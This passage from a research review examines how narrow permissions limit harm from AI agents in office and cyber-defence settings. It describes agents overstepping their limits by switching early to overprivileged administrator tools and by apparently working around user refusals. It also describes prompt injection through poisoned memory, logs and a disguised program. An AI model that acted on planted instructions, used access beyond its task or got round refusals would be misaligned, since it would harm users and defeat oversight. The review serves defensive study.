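Narrow permissions still limit what a poisoned memory can do. A rule about forwarding invoices has no effect in a session where the agent can't send email. But the rule stays in memory and can take effect in a later session where the agent has that permission, and Muruaga's record of forbidden combinations resets each session. The agent may also trust the rule as guidance by then, because it comes from the agent's own memory rather than a stranger's document.

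### Attackers can change their methods

An attacker who can no longer make an agent delete files may try to falsify its reports instead. Chang and colleagues tried 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office tasks on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two newer models that had resisted Hagverdiyev's attacks, and none succeeded. The researchers then had another model rewrite each attack to match the topic of the user's task, take effect only under a certain condition and change only the content of the agent's work. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded.

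The sample is small, and because the researchers made all three changes together, we can't tell which one mattered most. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about a low attack success rate on a standard benchmark. CaMeL, a defence that plans the agent's actions before it reads untrusted content and enforces rules on its tool calls, let through only one of the new attacks, but the agent using it completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks while under attack.

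Even if the attacker changes methods, narrow permissions greatly reduce harm that requires an action, a file or a combination of steps that the task doesn't need. This includes most of the theft and destruction in these experiments. Narrow permissions reduce misuse of a permitted action only as far as they specify its details, and they do little to prevent false content or changes to a memory that the agent has to update. The remaining harm may be a bad summary if the agent summarises news articles, but it may be most of what the attacker wanted if the agent makes payments or reports on the pressure in a pipeline.

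## What narrow permissions cost in ordinary work

Narrow permissions work well only if someone has correctly worked out what the agent needs for its task. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent is only allowed to read invoices and make payments, and a supplier sends a bill in euros. The agent has to look up an exchange rate but has no web access, so the bill stays unpaid until a person steps in.

An under-grant, the opposite of an over-grant, withholds a permission that a task needs. It usually causes trouble at once, while an over-grant may cause none for years, until an attacker or a careless agent uses it. This may be one reason why agents so often end up with too much access.

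### Why reducing one error tends to increase the other

An administrator who knew exactly what each task needed could avoid both errors. In practice, the administrator has to guess. Let p be the probability that a task needs a certain permission, u the cost of withholding it when the task needs it, and o the cost of granting it when the task doesn't. Granting the permission is the better choice when

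p × u > (1 − p) × o, or equivalently p > o ÷ (o + u)

Suppose granting an unnecessary permission to email outsiders does four times as much harm as withholding a necessary one. The administrator should then grant it only if p, the probability that the agent needs it, is above 0.8. For a low-risk permission, such as reading the company calendar, the threshold should be much lower. Raising a threshold prevents some unnecessary grants but also denies agents more of the permissions they need. Better estimates of p can reduce both kinds of error.

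### A test on office tasks

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured both errors on 600 requests that office workers in six departments of a fictional company might give an agent. Each request is labelled with the permissions it needs, out of 15 possible ones. The permissions are scored by risk, with four in the top tier worth 3 points each, eight in the middle tier worth 2 and three in the bottom tier worth 1, so an agent with all of them has 31 points. Noyan uses this total as a measure of the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker who controlled the agent could use.

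Noyan reduced the total in two steps. A role limit allowed every agent in a department the same permissions, which were those the department's work might need. Then a classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the requests, estimated the probability that each new request needed each permission. The agent received a permission only if its role allowed it and the estimate was above a threshold.

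On the other 100 requests, role limits alone removed 27.9% of the attack surface, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Many companies already have role limits, so a more realistic comparison uses them as the baseline. By that measure, the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining attack surface.

The classifier took away at least one necessary permission in 21% of the tasks, and the full system did so in 23%. These tasks would fail, or the agent would have to ask someone for the missing permission. Noyan had decided before the experiment that a system fit for real use should take away a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks.

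The 84.4% also includes permissions the system was wrong to remove. A system that granted no permissions would score 100% and complete no tasks. The classifier scored 84.2% without role limits. Adding them raised the score by 0.2 points by removing a permission from each of two tasks, but both tasks needed the permission they lost.

Every request in the test was legitimate, and nobody tried to manipulate the classifier, so the 84.4% figure doesn't measure how many attacks would fail. An attacker who could alter the request might cause the classifier to grant more permissions.

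### Moving the threshold

Noyan tested six sets of thresholds on the trained classifier and on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from Anthropic that saw only six examples. "Excess" is the average number of unneeded risk points a task received, and "missing" is the share of tasks that lost a necessary permission.

| Thresholds for high, middle and low risk | Trained classifier: excess | Trained classifier: missing | Haiku 4.5: excess | Haiku 4.5: missing |
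|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 0.5 for all | 0.65 | 22% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 1.26 | 11% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 2.88 | 10% |

Moving the trained classifier from its strictest thresholds to its loosest left 11 fewer tasks in 100 without a permission they needed, but more than doubled the excess. The amount of excess added by each improvement varied a lot. Haiku's last step gave one more task in 100 the permissions it needed and raised the excess from 1.26 to 2.88. Moving the trained classifier from the third row to the second reduced the excess without leaving any more tasks short of a permission. The test had only 100 tasks, so differences of one or two tasks could easily be chance.

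No setting met Noyan's limit. Haiku came closest, at exactly 10%, but its average precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) was 0.70 at that setting, below Noyan's second requirement of at least 0.90.

Noyan argues that a better classifier would no longer help much, because the permissions themselves are too coarse. The over-grants support this, since permission to read databases accounts for 34% of the trained classifier's weighted excess and covers both harmless and confidential data. The argument is weaker for under-grants, which were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. At some settings, Haiku had about half as many tasks with a missing permission while using the same 15 permissions, so the choice of classifier still matters.

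Noyan also tested rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, similar to Muruaga's. Under one rule, any agent outside the data department that could read databases lost permission to make web requests. With the classifier in place, the rules had nothing to remove. Without it, they blocked 31% of the data department's legitimate tasks, 22% of the security department's and 6% of engineering's.

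Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 failed because the rules were applied too early. These tasks did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair, but they lost one because their department's role happened to include both. Muruaga's program blocks one permission only after an agent has used the other, which should avoid most of these failures. Noyan recommends doing the same but has not tested it.

### Other ways to fit permissions to a task

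Noyan's system sets permissions once, before the agent starts. *Progent* (2025) combines general rules, such as allowing harmless read-only tools, with rules that a language model writes for the task and updates as the work goes on. These updates can add a missing permission that the agent needs partway through a task, but by then an attacker's text may have influenced what the agent asks for.

MiniScope works with the permissions that online services already offer, using their OAuth settings to reconstruct which permissions include which others, as Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* This can show where a narrower permission would be enough, but services often don't offer one as narrow as the task requires.

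CaMeL plans every step from the user's request alone, so it is better suited to "send this report to Alice" than to "do what Alice asks in her email", where the steps are in the email. CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without a defence (cited in *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026). Chang and colleagues' more recent figure of 27.5% is not comparable with the 77% because it comes from an agent under attack.

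Those early tests used models that are now well out of date, including GPT-4o for Progent. Newer tests of other designs found widely varying reductions in completed tasks. Muruaga's controls reduced the share of tasks completed by an agent using Sonnet 4.6 by between 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points, and AIRGuard reduced it by 18 points for an agent using Haiku 4.5.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no loss with SEAgent, which labels each tool and data source and checks how information flows between them. In the same comparison, IsolateGPT, an older design that keeps each tool in its own compartment, reduced task success by up to 34% and wrongly blocked up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools. Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

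*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) also reports no significant loss. Alhindi used seL4, a small operating-system core with mathematically proven security properties, to enforce permissions that nobody can change once the system is running. In the main example, a team of agents handles a company's bills. One agent can read suppliers' emails, another can approve payments and a third can make them. On AgentDojo, the limits cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 7%.

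That test used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so its attack figures are weak evidence about current agents. The small effect on ordinary work is still plausible for a team with one fixed job, as opposed to a general assistant.

### What agents do with spare permissions

An administrator worried about granting an agent too few permissions might leave it some extra ones and trust it to use them only when necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do so. In each of 544 scenarios, an agent had six tools, any of which could do the job. Three were ordinary, and three had more power than the job required, such as administrator access. The ordinary tools always failed on the first try with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and worked on the second. The powerful tools worked immediately.

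In one scenario, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, so the agent switched to an administrator's tool that skipped all the usual checks, without first retrying the enrolment tool or trying the other two ordinary tools.

Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failed tool calls made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

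Newer models may do better, and tools that always fail the first time probably lead to more switching than ordinary work does. None of the errors were permission refusals, so the test doesn't show how agents react to being deliberately blocked. But real tools do fail, and an agent can then use its spare permissions without any attacker's help.

Telling the agents to prefer less powerful tools, and to retry before switching, helped at first, but helped less once tools began to fail. General safety training that taught models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, which makes sense because enrolling a student is not a harmful request. After this training, the use of powerful tools fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one small model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in another.

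Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues rewarded models for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for switching to more powerful ones too early. This reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of early switching from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little effect on its general abilities. The training scenarios resembled the test scenarios, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere. Even a rate of 27% is a good reason to remove a powerful tool that the agent doesn't need.

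### Asking for permission

Another option is to start with narrow permissions and let the agent ask for more. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve actions as they came up, as of April 2026. If the user reads the request and judges it well, starting with too few permissions causes only a short delay.

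Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests, and in August it reported 97%. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests they look at plans more carefully.

People also seem to pay less attention as approval requests accumulate, an effect called approval fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command hidden among routine requests, testers blocked the command about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

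People give a more flattering account of how they handle permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so people might read requests more carefully if agents asked only about those actions.

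Reading a permission request carefully doesn't always help, because it may show a command but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run anything written in the file. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of interruptions.

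Narrow permissions can lead to broad ones. A user who is tired of answering permission prompts chooses "always allow", and Wang and colleagues point out that products have no good way of narrowing the permission again. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

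### Rules written in advance

Users might avoid this fatigue by deciding on rules beforehand. Yan tested the idea on 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. For another, a model allowed some actions and asked about the rest. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

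| | Approve everything | Model decides what to ask | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules answered fewer approval requests than the group that had to review every action, but it also blocked fewer unrequested actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. All three groups let the assistant do most of what they had asked for, so the stricter groups were not protected simply because they blocked everything.

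Fatigue from too many requests can't easily explain this result, because the people who answered the most requests blocked the most. The rules may have made people feel protected already, but the experiment didn't test that. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Some approvals were probably sensible. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Posting publicly that the user was away from home was more serious, and about half of the rules group approved it when asked.

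### What happens after a refusal

A refusal does little to disrupt the work if the agent can finish the task another way. When Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. In one of Anthropic's examples, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do.

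The check has the same trade-off as Noyan's thresholds. Its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of agents overstepping. Anthropic added a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first stage flags. This cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. An agent now loses about one harmless action in 250 and can usually recover by trying again.

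If no permitted method exists, the agent stalls. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, or stops if it is running without a user. An overnight job can therefore fail because of a few missing permissions, and nobody may notice until morning.

The agent may also keep looking for a way to do what the user refused. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking but carried on working. The programmer thought it had found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether it was still respecting them. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may be ruling out only that file, or anything that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users say which they mean.

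Hyland-Wood and colleagues saw a cruder version of the problem in a simulated town, where they allowed agents a limited number of each of four crimes. In one run, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and started punching instead. The researchers chose a model known for violence in such simulations, so this is weak evidence about office assistants. When they blocked all four crimes, the agents committed none of them in any run. A refusal is more likely to hold if it covers every route to the harm and leaves open a safe route to the user's goal.

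## Do narrow permissions weaken an agent that defends?

A missing permission may prevent a defending agent from stopping an intruder, whereas it usually just delays an office assistant. But it also limits the damage the defending agent can do by mistake or under an attacker's control.

The expected harm under a set of permissions P is roughly

L(P) = I(P) + O(P) + h × J(P)

An organisation's expected harm is I + O + hJ, where I is the harm from intrusions the agent fails to stop, O is the harm from services it breaks by mistake, J is the harm an attacker could do by hijacking the agent, and h is the probability of a hijacking. Removing permissions tends to raise I and lower O and J, so it leaves the organisation worse off only if I rises by more than O + hJ falls.

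A fair test would change only the defender's permissions and keep the model, network and attacks the same. It would measure all three kinds of harm, so some attacks would have to target the defender. A search of recent research found no such test, but several experiments cover parts of it.

### Defending one machine or all of them

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026). They set an agent to attack two simulated company networks for an hour at a time and varied how much of each network the defending agents could reach. The attacker's score was the number of "flags" it captured from the machines. In these runs, both sides used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

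| Defenders | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent, on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent with administrator access to every machine | 0 | 0 |

On the smaller network, the lone defender secured its web server within five minutes. The attacker got in through a second web server with the same flaw and then took four databases.

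The zeros are weaker evidence for giving defenders a wide reach than they appear. On the 30-machine network, the defenders' firewall rules made every server unreachable. At a real company, such rules would have stopped the attack but also taken down the website. The score counted only captured flags, so it would have been the same if the defenders had switched everything off.

The experiment varied the number of agents as well as their permissions. Thirty agents with one machine each stopped the attacker as completely as one agent with access to all 30, so it may be possible to cover a network without giving any single agent broad power. An attacker who hijacked one of the thirty would directly control one machine instead of the whole network. However, the thirty agents cost $63 in model fees, compared with $1.31 for the central agent.

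Broad access helped a weaker model much less. In a longer exercise on a more realistic company network, the defender had administrator passwords for every machine and a 30-minute head start. With no defender, the attacker took over 11 machines in about four hours. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took over six in about 12 hours, and with alias2-mini, a smaller model, it took over 11 in under five hours. The smaller model never changed the network's main passwords. Four hours in, it locked itself out of its own machine by turning off password logins before setting up another way to log in.

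Opus 4.6 did change the passwords, but it left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands Opus had used. The attacker logged in to that system and found a new administrator password in that record. An agent with broad permissions can therefore leave records that help an intruder as much as having those permissions would.

### Administrator access and broken services

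The servers that nobody could reach were not a freak result. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests in which two teams of agents each defended one machine and attacked the other team's identical machine for 15 minutes. The defending agents had full administrator access, while the attacking agents received only an address. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The results for the 46 teams depend heavily on what counts as a successful defence:

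| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It also kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| It also kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers only by the loosest standard. Of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. Some agents fixed the flaw correctly but broke something else, such as the remote-login settings. In eight of the 11 matches with a winner, neither side had captured a flag, so service availability decided the result.

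Every defender had the same permissions, so we can't tell from the contests whether narrower ones would have worked better. The contests do show that O can be large when an agent has full control of a machine. A defender that could edit the vulnerable application but not the login settings would have avoided some of the outages, though not those its own fix caused. The 15.2% figure also partly reflects luck, since a team got credit for keeping intruders out even if the opposing attacker failed to find a flaw.

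### A defender with a single power

At the other extreme, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, let their defending agents take only one action, blocking a network connection. An alert starts the agent, which can then make a limited number of read-only searches of the network's records but can't run commands. It then fills in a structured report, naming a target and stating whether it has confirmed an attack. Ordinary software applies the block only after checking that the report is complete and that the requested action is on the agent's list of permitted actions.

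The agent faced 18 trials of a simulated attack based on the methods of DarkSide, the ransomware group that hit the Colonial Pipeline in 2021. In 13 trials, it blocked the right connection and contained the attack. In four, the software rejected the agent's report as malformed, and in one the agent decided not to act.

The agents never requested an action that wasn't on the list, so no such request caused any of the five failures. Four came from the checking process. This is a drawback of strict checks, but better formatting could probably reduce it. The test had no unrestricted agent for comparison, and a network block could stop the simulated attack. The same agents could not have removed an intruder's software or repaired a damaged machine.

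Barbieri and colleagues did not test false alarms or prompt injection. They argue that a hijacked agent could do nothing worse than block connections, which gives it a much smaller J than an agent with administrator access. Blocking a connection could still be serious if it carries a hospital's test results. They plan to have the software reject any target that doesn't appear in the records the agent has read, but an attacker who can make a healthy server look suspicious could get past that check.

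### More powers in a simulator

CybORG is a simulator in which agents learn to defend a network by trial and error, guided by a score. These agents aren't language models, but they choose from a fixed list of actions, so researchers can test the effect of lengthening the list. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added three actions: patching a machine so that attacks on it fail more often, isolating it from the network, and reconnecting it. With the longer list, the agent learned a policy "approximately equivalent" to the one it learned with the original list.

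This is weak evidence that the extra powers made no difference. The researchers also removed six actions that set up decoys, changed the information the agent received and rescaled the score, and the effects of these changes could have cancelled out. The value of isolation also depended on a penalty they chose, which ranged from 0.2 points for a user's computer to 0.5 for the attacker's final target. The result does support what they set out to show, that agents could still learn in a more realistic simulator.

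CybORG scores are also hard to interpret. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited a later competition built on the simulator, using its two standard defenders. The simulator deducts a point each time a defender orders a machine restored from a clean copy, even when it discards the order because the defender is still busy with something else. The published reward tables don't list this penalty.

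Turning off one defender's check for whether it was busy lowered its score by 146 points per run and more than doubled its losses, although its actions on the network were exactly the same. For the other defender, the penalty made up 41.4% of all losses. Two identical defenders could also differ by up to 14.9 points over 100 runs by chance.

The audit covers only the later competition, so these faults may not affect Tholl and colleagues' result. But it shows that a defender can lose points without defending any worse, so anyone who uses such a simulator to compare permissions should report intrusions, outages and charges separately.

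### Attacks through the logs

None of these experiments measured what happens when an attacker hijacks the defender. Other researchers have studied this, mostly by planting text in logs. An attacker can do this without an account, because websites often log malformed requests, including whatever the sender wrote.

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models as agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems. Each agent could read logs and request any command, which the test software intercepted instead of running. Shah hid 32 different attacks in realistic logs and tried each one five times. These are the shares of trials in which some of the models requested the attacker's exact command:

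| Model | Told it could fix problems | Told only to investigate and report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The agents had the same tools in both columns, and only the instructions differed. Telling an agent not to act worked well for most models, but Llama still followed the attacker in almost a third of trials. Giving the agents only tools that read would have stopped all of the attacker's commands for every model, but it would also have stopped the agents from fixing anything. A read-only credential for the cloud account would not have been enough, because six of the 32 attacks were meant to run code on the agent's own machine.

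Sonnet 4.6 never requested the planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it requested another command that the study classed as dangerous. It requested no dangerous commands when the logs were harmless, so the planted text probably still affected its behaviour. Llama requested dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, which suggests it would be unsafe as a defender even if nobody attacked it. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, so these figures are approximate.

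Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both flagged the same text when it appeared outside a log. The surrounding timestamps and error messages apparently made the attacks look like routine maintenance.

The attack in the telemetry experiment with the 90% success rate (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, 2025) needed no advance knowledge of the target. A program explored the system, found inputs that the system would record and wrote the misleading text itself. *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier on Security, 2025) highlights one possible result, in which the agent "repairs" a system by replacing a program with an older, vulnerable version.

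Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that cleans the records before the agent reads them. It relies on telemetry having a regular structure and little text from users. They report that it reliably blocked their attacks without making the agent worse at its job. This is encouraging because the agent keeps both its access to the records and its power to act. The defence may work less well on records with a lot of free text, such as emails or support tickets. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, adds that the experiment does not show how safe such agents are in real operations.

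### Misleading a defender that can only read

An attacker can still deceive a defending agent that has no power to act. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini no tools. The model read log entries and classified them, summarised them or recommended a response. In each condition, 120 of the 200 entries both recorded an attack and contained text meant to mislead the model.

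The most effective attack on classification was text that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority. Without defences, the model marked 68% of log entries containing such text as harmless. Warning it that log fields were untrusted data reduced this to 15%, but limiting its output to a few fixed labels reduced it only to 33%. Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the log's structure worked 96% of the time without defences and 38% when the model had to choose from prepared answers. When the model was asked to recommend a response, up to 39% of attacks led it to advise doing nothing.

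GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so current ones probably do better. Even with this model, the oldest attack, telling it to ignore its instructions, never worked when the task was to classify entries. But the limit the study found in read-only access matters more for a defender than for most other agents, because a false report that nothing is wrong could be what an intruder needs.

### Security reviews that run the attacker's code

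Companies also use coding agents to look for flaws in software that strangers have written. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on this kind of work. Two researchers at the institute, which studies AI policy, added misleading documentation and a disguised harmful program to a copy of a real open-source library, then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both agents ran the program, which let the attacker execute commands on the user's machine.

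The agents ran in modes where a model, rather than the user, approves most actions. The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked without changes on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the source code supplied with it but ran it anyway. AI Now says it repeated the attack successfully "numerous times" but gives no success rate.

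AI Now Institute's main argument is that the attack uses only the access the job requires. An agent that tests software has to run code, so removing that permission would lose some of the benefit. Requiring people to approve every command would defeat the purpose of automation, and tired reviewers might approve a harmful one. The institute therefore advises against any use of agents for cyber defence in sensitive settings.

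This seems too strong as a general rule. Part of a security review is reading, and an agent that could only read the library would not have run the program, though it would miss flaws that appear only when the software is running. A company could also run the tests on a disposable machine with no passwords and no route to its other systems. The institute is right to reply that such barriers have flaws, but its demonstration did not include breaking out of one. In the attack it demonstrated, an intruder who reached such a machine would have gained very little.

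### When a defender cuts off its own users

A defending agent can also do serious damage when there is no attacker, by responding to a false alert. Most security alerts are false. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study in which security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% came from real attacks.

At that rate, about five of the 50,000 alerts a company might get in a day would reflect real attacks. An agent that wrongly acted on one false alert in a thousand would make about 50 mistakes a day, or ten for every real attack alert. Several alerts often concern the same machine, so the agent might cut off fewer than 50 machines, but even a few wrongly cut off could be too many.

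One mistake can also lead to others. Imagine that a payroll server starts sending a lot of data to a new address at midnight. The agent suspects theft and isolates the server, but the transfer was a new backup. In the morning the payroll staff can't get in and keep trying their passwords. The agent mistakes the failed logins for password guessing and suspends the accounts. Each step looks reasonable from the records, but the agent caused the failed logins itself by isolating the server.

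Automated security products can already cut people off. Prinos and Brush ran repeated simulated attacks in a lab protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product with automatic responses. Alerts from earlier runs built up until the product rated the machines as high risk. It then locked user accounts and isolated machines during later runs, and several of those runs produced almost no results. The researchers' software could reconnect the machines, but someone had to unlock each user by hand.

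The product was reacting to simulated attacks, so these weren't ordinary false alarms. They show that old alerts can trigger a response long after the event, and that restoring access may take more work than removing it. An attacker could also make healthy machines look infected so that the defender shuts them down. The power to isolate machines therefore adds to both O and J, even though it may be the best way to reduce I.

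### The cost of seeing less

People who argue that narrow permissions weaken a defender may mean that it sees less, can do less, or has to wait. The evidence is different for each.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, measured the first by hiding some of the logs from agents that were investigating simulated intrusions. They worked out how many of the intruder's actions an investigator could still prove from what remained:

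| Logs available | Intruder's actions with enough evidence |
|---|---|
| All | 97.3% |
| Only those from individual machines | 85.3% |
| All types, but each kept for a limited time | 65.3% |
| Only those from the network | 37.3% |

Most of the intrusion became impossible to prove without the machines' own logs, but losing the network logs did fairly little damage. Shortening the period covered did more harm than removing the network logs. An administrator restricting what a defender reads should therefore consider what each source can be used to prove, because the number of sources removed is a poor guide to the harm done.

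The agents also missed much of the evidence they were allowed to see. On average across all the conditions, the eleven models found enough evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions and cited enough in their reports for only 25.0%. Among actions that were provable with or without the network logs, the share documented in the reports fell only slightly when those logs were unavailable, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But more than a third of the actions that the agents had documented with full logs were missing from the new reports, replaced by different ones. This change may not show up in an average score or a single successful trial.

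Many of these models were limited more by skill than by access to evidence. That may change as models improve, because an agent that is better at finding evidence loses more when an administrator hides some of it. With full logs, GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence for 80.3% of the provable actions, compared with 59.0% for MiniMax-M3.

Limiting how much an agent reads at a time may weaken its defence less than hiding a whole type of log. One of the PocketAgents defenders had more records than its searches could return, so it grouped the traffic by program, destination and port, and still found the server controlling the attack.

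### The cost of doing less

The second loss depends on whether the agent would have known what to do. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a read-only copy of a hacked machine's disk, along with its security alerts, and asked them to explain the intrusion and plan the repairs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across the two tasks. No model both found every problem and planned a complete repair in any of the ten cases.

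Every model was worse at planning repairs than at finding problems, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 percentage points. The agents usually suggested the obvious first fix but left out much of the rest. On average, they also detected only 58.8% of the hidden programs and settings that let an intruder return.

An agent that carried out one of these plans would often have left the intruder a way back in, however much authority it had, and might also have made people believe the problem was solved. For repairs of this kind, having the agent write a plan for a person to complete probably weakens the defence little. It weakens the defence more when the agent would get a simple action right, such as the block that contained 13 of the 18 PocketAgents attacks. Narrow permissions also greatly weakened the lone defenders in the experiment that compared access to one machine with access to all of them,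 because these defenders could not act on the other machines the attacker was using.

### The cost of waiting

A defender may have all the powers it needs but have to get a person's approval before using them. The simulated networks give a rough idea of how long it could wait. Without a defender, the attacker captured its first flag after 29 minutes on the smaller network and 22 minutes on the larger one. Opus 4.6 took between four and 15 minutes to secure the machines. A person would therefore have had between seven and 25 minutes to approve the work before the first loss, and in practice less, because an attacker has to get into a machine before it can take anything. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted hours, which left more time for approval.

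A defender can do some of its most useful work before an attack. In an exercise modelled on a hospital group and a government agency, the defender used its 30-minute head start to remove old malware and tighten the firewalls. It detected the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and blocked them 16 minutes later, without losing a machine. Only the final block was urgent, so someone could have approved the firewall changes days earlier without weakening the defence.

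Even that success may have depended less on speed than it seems. When alias2-mini defended the same organisations, it put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of on the firewalls, and the attacker still made no progress. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, both in place before either agent started, were enough to keep the attacker out.

On the company network without those protections, the smaller model, alias2-mini, noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But Opus 4.6 had already changed the main passwords, and it lost six machines, compared with 11 for alias2-mini.

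## How to choose an agent's permissions

An organisation can compare permission scopes by adding up the expected losses from hijackings, other intrusions and the agent's own mistakes. For a permission scope s, the total over a year is

L(s) = q·H(s) + a·M(s) + F(s)

Here q is the probability that an attacker hijacks the agent, and H(s) is the loss if that happens. The probability of some other intrusion is a, and M(s) is the part of the resulting loss that the agent fails to prevent. F(s) is the expected loss from the agent's own mistakes.

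A company's security lead could use this formula for one agent, and a regulator or standards body could use it for a class of agents. The formula also applies to an office assistant if a is the chance that important work comes up and M is the loss from work the assistant can't finish.

### An invented example

Suppose a company is choosing between three scopes for an agent that defends its network. A read-only agent can investigate and raise alerts. An agent with reversible containment can also take steps that are easy to undo, such as disconnecting a machine or suspending a login. An agent with full control can also delete programs, rebuild machines and change anyone's permissions. The numbers below are invented, with a = 0.1, q = 0.02 and losses in thousands of dollars.

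| Scope | H | M | F | q·H | a·M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 5 | 300 | 0 | 0.1 | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| Reversible containment | 40 | 120 | 1 | 0.8 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| Full control | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 32.0 |

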